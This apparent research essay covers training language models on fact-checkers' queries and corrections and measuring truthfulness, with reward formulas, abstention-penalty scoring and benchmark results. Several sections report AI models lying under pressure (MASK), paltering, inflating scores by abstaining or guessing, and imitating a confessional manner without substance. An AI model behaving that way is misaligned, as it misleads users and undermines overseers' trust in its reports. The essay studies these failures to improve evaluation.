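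The researchers then trained the model on new statements with the same tags but no accompanying questions. The model absorbed more from statements with the reliable tag. Nothing in the tags themselves could have caused this, so the model must have learned it from how reliable each tag had been earlier. The effect was small, but it appeared across 20 repetitions and tended to be larger in bigger models. In a test that asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did even better on statements with a tag it had never seen before, which remains unexplained.

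This suggests that a "fact-checked" label would work only if labelled documents agreed with the rest of the training data more often than unlabelled ones, so that the label helped the model predict other text. The word itself may have little effect. Such agreement is plausible for widely reported events. But if a person's birthplace appears only in one register and one mistaken profile, no other text in the data supports either one.

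### Learning from queries and corrections

A checker's file shows a person noticing that a statement has too little support and deciding what to do next, which finished articles rarely show. Each query could become a worked example, with the draft and the writer's notes as the input and, as the target, the question "What supports Stockholm apart from the profile?" followed by a search for the register. This would address the mismatch Leo Gao describes more directly than polished text does, because the model would learn how the writer obtained the missing information.

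No published experiment seems to have trained a model on a magazine's fact-checking files and measured whether it then wrote more truthfully. A magazine would also have to remove confidential sources and private phone numbers before sharing its files. The model might learn only the manner of a fact-checker, as some models trained to confess learned only the manner of confessing. For example, it could query every birthplace in the same words without looking any of them up. Researchers could test for this by checking whether the model mainly questions statements that turn out to be false.

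AI systems can already do much of the checking. Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025) described programs that find claims worth checking and match them to earlier fact-checks. Full Fact, a British charity, said then that it never asked a model whether a claim was true, because no model could answer reliably.

*Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, November 2026) describes an AI agent that checked 82 photographs from social media overnight. One supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children buying a video game in 2004. The agent noticed Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found that this edition wasn't due in North American shops until June 2005. Caulfield had tuned the system on a couple of hundred examples and still wanted a human to validate the results. This is one developer's account of an agent that checks other people's claims, and it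 doesn't show whether practice at checking makes a model more careful in its own answers.

Corrections are easier to turn into training data because each one provides both an input, the draft with the checker's findings, and a target, the revised text. Luo and colleagues tested something close to this, using programs instead of human checkers. They worked with models that reason through a request before answering. An automatic checker searched the web for evidence on each reasoning step and marked the step as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then revised the answer, cutting or softening whatever depended on unreliable steps and adding nothing new. The researchers trained the models on the marked reasoning and the revised answer together.

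In a sample of 1,000 answers, the revision raised the average share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%. On the combined score described above, the training raised Qwen3 8B from 65.6 to 69.1 and Llama 3.1 8B from 61.5 to 71.8, more than either reinforcement learning reward achieved in the same comparison. On biographies, Qwen3 8B rose from 39.9 to 49.7. The marks and edits resemble a checker's pencil marks, cuts and hedges, but GPT-5 could not bring in outside facts, so it could not make corrections like the change from Stockholm to Uppsala.

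Correction records also carry a risk because they repeat the original error. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on documents that made false claims, each labelled at the top as synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. Although the models could recognise the label when asked, training on the documents still made them more likely to treat the claims as true, and the labels weakened this effect only for egregious falsehoods. An archive of notes such as "the profile gives Stockholm, which is wrong" might therefore teach a model that Stockholm is correct.

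Supervised fine-tuning offers a possible safeguard. The mistaken draft can appear only in the request, which the loss usually ignores, with the corrected sentence as the target. Training then never directly raises the probability of "Stockholm". Nobody appears to have tested whether this safeguard is enough.

### One sentence through the whole sequence

The checker's file on Lindqvist can now supply all five kinds of training signal. The results depend heavily on which documents the training system can access.

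Claim checking comes first. The table shows how the draft and the corrected sentence, "Karin Lindqvist was born in Uppsala in 1951," score under the first term of Meta's reward, $F/(T+1)$, and under the all-or-nothing reward.

| Documents the checking program finds | Draft: Meta's term | Corrected: Meta's term | Draft: all-or-nothing | Corrected: all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parish register and the academy's list of winners | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
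| Newspaper profile only | 0.75 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |

If the program finds only the profile, both rewards favour the false version. This could easily happen, because many registers are not on the open web. Even with the right documents, a reward can only strengthen sentences that the model writes. If the model gives Uppsala a probability of 2%, the city will appear in at least one of four attempts only about 8% of the time. In most groups of answers, the highest-scoring answer would be the one that omits the birthplace. Researchers have tested this kind of reward thoroughly, but only with automatic checkers.

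In the citation example, the model gets the question and the register entry, and learns to answer "Uppsala" and cite the entry. Developers have trained models to cite sources in this way since WebGPT. If the prompt contained the profile instead, the same training would reward the model for answering "Stockholm" and citing the profile just as accurately.

For pretraining, a transcript of the register would carry the archive's web address as a label, and the profile would carry the newspaper's. Labels like these have made pretraining more efficient. The idea that they would lead a model to rely on the archive over the newspaper is based on the experiment with random tags.

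The query to the writer would become a worked example, though this is only a proposal. Given the draft and the profile, the model would be trained to ask about Stockholm, search for the register and call the academy. Because a model in training can't phone Lindqvist's daughter, the example would have to include what she said.

The last signal is the correction pair. If the input contains only the draft, the model has to memorise "Uppsala" as an unfamiliar fact, with the side effects that Gekhman and colleagues measured. If the input also contains the register entry and the academy's reply, the model can learn to revise a sentence to fit better evidence. It could apply that skill to the Portuguese engineer if given an obituary that lists Porto and a baptismal record that lists Braga. Researchers have tested such pairs where the correction cuts or softens a claim, but not where a fact-checker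 replaces one city with another.

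## How to test for truth without rewarding tone

A developer who trains a model on a fact-checker's corrections still has to test whether the model now makes fewer false statements. Several common tests can't show this, because a model can raise its score by saying less, guessing more often or sounding more confident.

### Where automatic claim checking fails

Programs did most of the scoring in the biography experiments, and they can make mistakes at every step, from splitting an answer into claims to judging the evidence.

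Suppose a model writes that the Portuguese engineer resigned because his second bridge collapsed. The program may split this into "he resigned" and "his second bridge collapsed". If the bridge did collapse but he resigned because of illness, both claims are true although the sentence is false. Splitting can also produce fragments that nobody could check. Becker and colleagues found that FActScore's method often did this with general requests, for example by not replacing a pronoun with a name or by treating a remark about the answer itself as a claim. For one of their training sets they used VeriScore instead, a 2024 tool that extracts only checkable claims.

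FActScore compares biographies with Wikipedia, so a true detail that Wikipedia omits counts against the model. Later checkers search the web. SAFE, which Google DeepMind researchers released in 2024, runs searches about each claim and evaluates the results. Web searches cover many more subjects but can also turn up a mistaken source, such as the newspaper profile of Lindqvist.

Often a search finds no evidence for or against a claim, and Becker and colleagues left such claims out of their scores. Suppose a biography of the engineer contains ten claims. Web pages support four and contradict one, and no page mentions the other five, which the model invented. Leaving out those five gives a score of 80%, while counting them as unsupported gives 40%. Models easily get obscure details wrong, and web pages are least likely to contradict those details.

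Min and colleagues reported that their automatic FActScore came within 2% of the score from human checkers, but a close match in overall scores can hide disagreement about individual claims, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If 60 of 100 claims are true, and a program wrongly rejects eight true ones and wrongly accepts eight false ones, it still reports 60%.

SAFE agreed with crowd workers on 72% of about 16,000 individual claims. Its developers re-examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. If those cases were typical, SAFE was wrong on about 7% of all claims, not counting mistakes it shared with the crowd workers. That error rate may be good enough for comparing two models, but it is riskier in a training reward, because training makes a model more likely to produce the false claims that SAFE accepts.

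Claim checking also can't detect what an answer leaves out. A biography that praises both of the engineer's bridges but omits that one collapsed gets a perfect score if every sentence in it is true. The paltering by Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant would pass for the same reason.

Abstaining can also raise a model's score. Becker and colleagues tested three public versions of OLMo 3 7B, from successive stages of its training, on 500 biographies. Their FActScore counts abstentions as perfect answers, so the last column leaves them out.

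| Last training stage | Abstentions | FActScore | FActScore without abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9 | 34.7 | about 34 |
| DPO | 200 | 66.3 | about 44 |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 229 | 72.4 | about 49 |

The official score more than doubled. When counted only for the people the model described, the score rose by about 16 points, and the later versions had probably skipped the hardest cases.

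SAFE's developers proposed a score that also rewards detail. For an answer with $S$ supported and $N$ unsupported claims,

$$F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad P = \frac{S}{S+N}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of supported claims a reader would want. With $K$ at 20, an answer with two claims, both supported, scores 0.18. One with twenty claims, fifteen of them supported, scores 0.75. But an abstention scores zero, the same as an answer that is wrong throughout, so the model may as well guess. It can also earn credit for true padding, like the early Meta model that wrote about immigration law instead of Leon Wildes.

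### Making a wrong answer cost more than none

Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that hallucinations persist through later training partly because models are rewarded for guessing. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, abstaining can never score better than guessing, because a guess always has some chance of being right. They examined ten widely used benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, WildBench, a model grades answers from 1 to 10, and an answer that admits ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Developers choose data and methods partly by such scores, so a training set that taught a model to abstain could look like a failure.

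Their remedy is to charge for mistakes. One first chooses a confidence threshold $t$. A right answer then earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, as in Goldberg's scheme. (The 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2.)

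Suppose a test asks for 100 birthplaces. A well-calibrated model is 90% sure of 40 of them and 40% sure of the other 60.

| Strategy | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right-or-wrong score | Score at $t = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | −60 |
| Answer only the 40 | 36 | 4 | 60 | 36 | 24 |

The model knows the same things in both rows, and the scoring rule alone decides which strategy looks better.

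Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in human exams. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, add that each question should state the penalty, so that a model can guess when there is none and abstain when it is high. They tried this approach, which they call an open rubric, with four models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Each cell gives the score without the safeguard, then with it.

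| Model | No penalty | Unstated penalty of 1 | Stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's score when only accuracy counted, but raised it under a penalty of 1, even when the question didn't mention the penalty. So the penalty itself is the main reason caution scores better. Stating the penalty also made the models guess less, even without the safeguard.

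The models still guessed too much. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better answering "I don't know" to every question.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics have limits. People rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be, so a model that adjusts well to a stated penalty may still be too cautious or not cautious enough in ordinary use. The rule also has categories only for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, not for hedged answers such as "probably Porto".

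### What recent models score

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark on this principle, *AA-Omniscience*, for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its questions cover business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. A right answer raises the net score, a wrong answer lowers it by the same amount, and an abstention leaves it unchanged, so guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 50% likely to be right.

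Different models led on different measures in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026). Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54 on a scale from −100 to 100. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Of the questions it didn't get right, it answered 4% incorrectly and abstained or answered partially on the rest.

By these figures, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59 of 100 questions right and 5 wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68 right and 22 wrong, for a net score of 46. With no penalty for wrong answers, Claude scores 9 points higher. With a penalty of 3 points each, Gemini scores about 44 and Claude about 2. Either model might abstain more if told about the higher penalty, so the last comparison describes these answers and not the best either model could do.

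The best net score has risen quickly, from 33 in an earlier 2026 snapshot from Artificial Analysis to 54. The lowest hallucination rate in that snapshot was 17%. The rise in net score probably understates the improvement, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Leaked questions don't seem to explain the rise, since scores on the published and secret questions were almost identical across 86 models.

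### Separating lies from mistakes

A wrong answer on AA-Omniscience could be an honest mistake. To rule that out, the MASK benchmark by Ren and colleagues compares a model's statement under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. The researchers ask the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no facts, add two related questions. Another language model identifies which version of the fact each reply gives. A statement made under pressure counts as a lie only if the neutral answers agree with each other and the statement contradicts them.

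The pressure prompts fall into six types. Some concern well-known facts or facts supplied in the prompt. Others ask for disinformation, invented statistics or the continuation of a text, or push the model to stand by an earlier lie. On 150 cases that the researchers labelled by hand, the automatic verdict matched their labels 86.4% of the time.

MASK's headline honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so it too gives an evasive reply as much credit as a truthful one. In the 2025 results, the most honest model by this measure scored 73.4%, but no model openly told the truth in more than 46% of cases. One should therefore look at the truthful, evasive and false replies separately.

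Honesty still varies widely between models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports an honesty score of 88.3% for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and about 45% for Meta's Code World Model, which was similar to the other models in the comparison. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a study that used the same approach and found that honesty differed even among models of similar size and accuracy. It suggests that training data and alignment methods play a part, which is consistent with the idea that a developer's choice of text matters.

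An average can also hide which kinds of lying changed. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, pushing a model's activations towards honesty helped most with known facts and facts in the prompt, and less with statistics.

MASK works only on facts about which a model gives consistent answers, and this is its main limitation for testing the effect of verified text. If a model names a different birthplace for the engineer each time, it has no belief to contradict, so MASK can't classify its answer as a lie. MASK also doesn't measure lies of omission. Fine-tuning can change which questions a model answers consistently, so a fair comparison of two trained models should use only questions that both still answer consistently.

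### The same facts in a different tone

To measure the effect of tone, researchers have to show people the same information in different words. The authoritative and cautious answers that Hosking and colleagues collected also differed in content and length, so comparing them can't fully isolate the effect of tone. In a 2024 experiment that comes closer, Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave people medical questions with answers from a fictional AI search engine, some of which began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". Among 404 participants, first-person doubt made people agree with the system less and made their final answers more accurate. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

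The same method can test a grader, human or automated. A tester writes four versions of a biography: true and plain, true and authoritative, false and plain, and false and authoritative. Suppose the grader scores them 3.6, 4.2, 3.5 and 4.1 out of 5. An authoritative tone adds 0.6 to the score, and truth adds 0.1. A developer who used these scores for preference training would mostly teach the model to sound authoritative.

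A clean test of tone would change only formality, structure, length and citation format. It would leave hedges alone, because "born in Porto" and "probably born in Porto" make different claims. A separate calibration test would measure how well the hedges fit the evidence.

Developers can also measure style directly. Artificial Analysis runs AA-PersonalityBench, which rates 30 traits of how a model communicates and measures 21 other features of its writing, regardless of whether the answers are correct. Running such a test before and after fine-tuning would show how much the model's style changed. Artificial Analysis's version of a benchmark for legal work also prevents polish from making up for an invented fact, because a document with a material hallucination gets no credit even if it meets every other criterion.

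### How journalists judged AI answers

Journalists can catch much of what claim checking misses. In the largest assessment of this kind, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, had 22 news organisations in 18 countries examine ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity (*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, BBC/EBU, 2025).

Each organisation put the same 30 questions to the free versions of the four assistants in May and June 2025, in 14 languages overall. The prompts asked the assistants to use that organisation's own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers on five criteria:

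- whether the facts and any direct quotations were accurate
- whether the cited sources supported the claims
- whether the answer separated opinion from fact
- whether it added a point of view that the source didn't contain
- whether it gave a non-expert enough context

According to the German broadcaster DW, which took part, the journalists didn't know which assistant had written an answer.

They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

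| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini's sourcing weighs heavily on the total. Without Gemini, about 34% of answers had a significant problem.

One of Gemini's answers shows why the extra criteria matter. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a joke from a satirical radio segment as fact, altered a quotation and linked to an unrelated video from a British newspaper. A claim checker that found the segment could have marked several of the answer's claims as supported.

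Results also varied by type of question. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant problems in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A test made up only of questions about birthplaces would therefore be a poor measure of how a model handles a disputed or fast-moving story.

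The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, including extra ones that some organisations added. The BBC and EBU also published a toolkit for developers that lists an over-confident tone as a separate error. It also lists refusing a legitimate question as an error, so a model can't avoid errors by refusing to answer.

The study measures how well finished products find and use news, not what their models learned in training. The broadcasters also had an interest in the results, because they were judging how assistants treated their own work. The results are now old, and the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% to 37% between the BBC's own two rounds of testing. DW reported that the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no 2026 repeat appears to have followed. At a United Nations side event in July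 2026, the EBU called for AI companies to be accountable for the accuracy of AI-generated news, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 2025 figures.

Newsrooms that want to run their own tests have little research to draw on. Dungee (2026), in *Methods for Evaluating AI Tools in Journalism*, a briefing from the Center for News, Technology and Innovation, found that research on AI in journalism has paid little attention to how to evaluate the tools. News providers first used AI mainly to produce content, with 100% accuracy as the goal, but they now use it for more complex work that no single measure fits. In an introductory note, the center's director, Amy Mitchell, lists questions that need research, including how well human review and correction work and how to adjust an evaluation when the model changes.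 If nobody has measured how many errors a newsroom's reviewers catch, a developer who trains on their verified text can't know how accurate it is. CJR's *Journalists need their own benchmark tests for AI tools* (2025) argues that AI companies' tests don't measure what matters in a newsroom, and that journalists should build their own.

### An experiment with matched biographies

Even a perfect test can't isolate the effect of fact-checking if the training texts differ in other ways. Because a correction such as Uppsala for Stockholm changes both truth and familiarity, the experiment has to vary the two separately:

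1. Writers draft 2,000 short biographies. Professional fact-checkers mark every claim as true or false and collect further true facts about each person.
2. Researchers question the base model about each claim in several wordings. A claim is familiar if the model usually produces it, whether or not it is true. "Stockholm" is familiar and false, and "Uppsala" is unfamiliar and true.
3. They build four sets of answers to the same 2,000 requests. Two sets contain only familiar claims and two only unfamiliar ones. Within each pair, one set keeps false claims at the rate the checkers found in the drafts. The other replaces each false claim with a true one that is equally familiar or unfamiliar.
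4. A program rewrites all four sets in a plain style and again in an authoritative style, at the same length and with the same number of refusals. This gives eight training sets.
5. Readers who know nothing about the subjects try to tell checked answers from unchecked ones. If they succeed, the rewriting has let a difference in style through.
6. Researchers train three copies of the base model on each set, with different random settings, which makes 24 runs.

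Checking the biographies in the first step would take 300 hours at nine minutes each, as in the FActScore study. At an hour each, which allows for some work with archives, it would take one person about a year.

The tests should use people and topics from outside the training sets. To measure accuracy, researchers would have the models write biographies of 1,000 people, some of whom the base model knows about, and answer questions on health and law. They would report true claims, false claims and abstentions separately, score short answers under several penalties for errors, and have fact-checkers re-examine a sample of the automatic verdicts. They would use MASK-style prompts to test honesty on facts that every copy still knows, and calculate ECE and Brier scores from the models' stated confidence. Readers without access to sources would rate how authoritative each answer seems.

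A thousand people should be enough to detect modest effects. If the difference between two models' scores for the same person has a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error for the average difference is about 1.5 points. With the 183 people in the FLAME pilot, it would be about 3.6 points, too large to interpret a gap of 2.2 points.

The four hypotheses from the start predict different patterns, and so does Schulman's argument about guessing:

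| If the model learns | Checked compared with unchecked text | Familiar compared with unfamiliar claims | Honesty and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| New facts | Better only on people in the training set | No difference for new people | No change |
| A habit of truthfulness | Better on new people and on other topics | Little difference | Fewer lies after checked text |
| Better use of its knowledge | Better on new people the base model knew about | Familiar claims help more | Honesty unchanged; Brier score improves as accuracy does |
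| Tone alone | No difference | No difference | Honesty unchanged; stated confidence follows the writing style |
| To guess beyond its knowledge | Little difference | Unfamiliar claims cause more false statements, even when they are all true | Too confident after unfamiliar claims |

Under every hypothesis, the authoritative rewriting should make answers seem more authoritative. If the model learns only tone, perceived authority will rise while accuracy stays the same across all eight sets.

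A drawback of the rewriting is that it removes the fact-checkers' own wording, including phrases such as "according to parish records" that tie a claim to its evidence. Two additional training sets could keep that wording, one with the hedges where the checkers put them and the other with the same hedges moved to random claims. If models trained on the first set were better calibrated than models trained on the second, they would be learning more than a cautious tone from the checkers' hedges.
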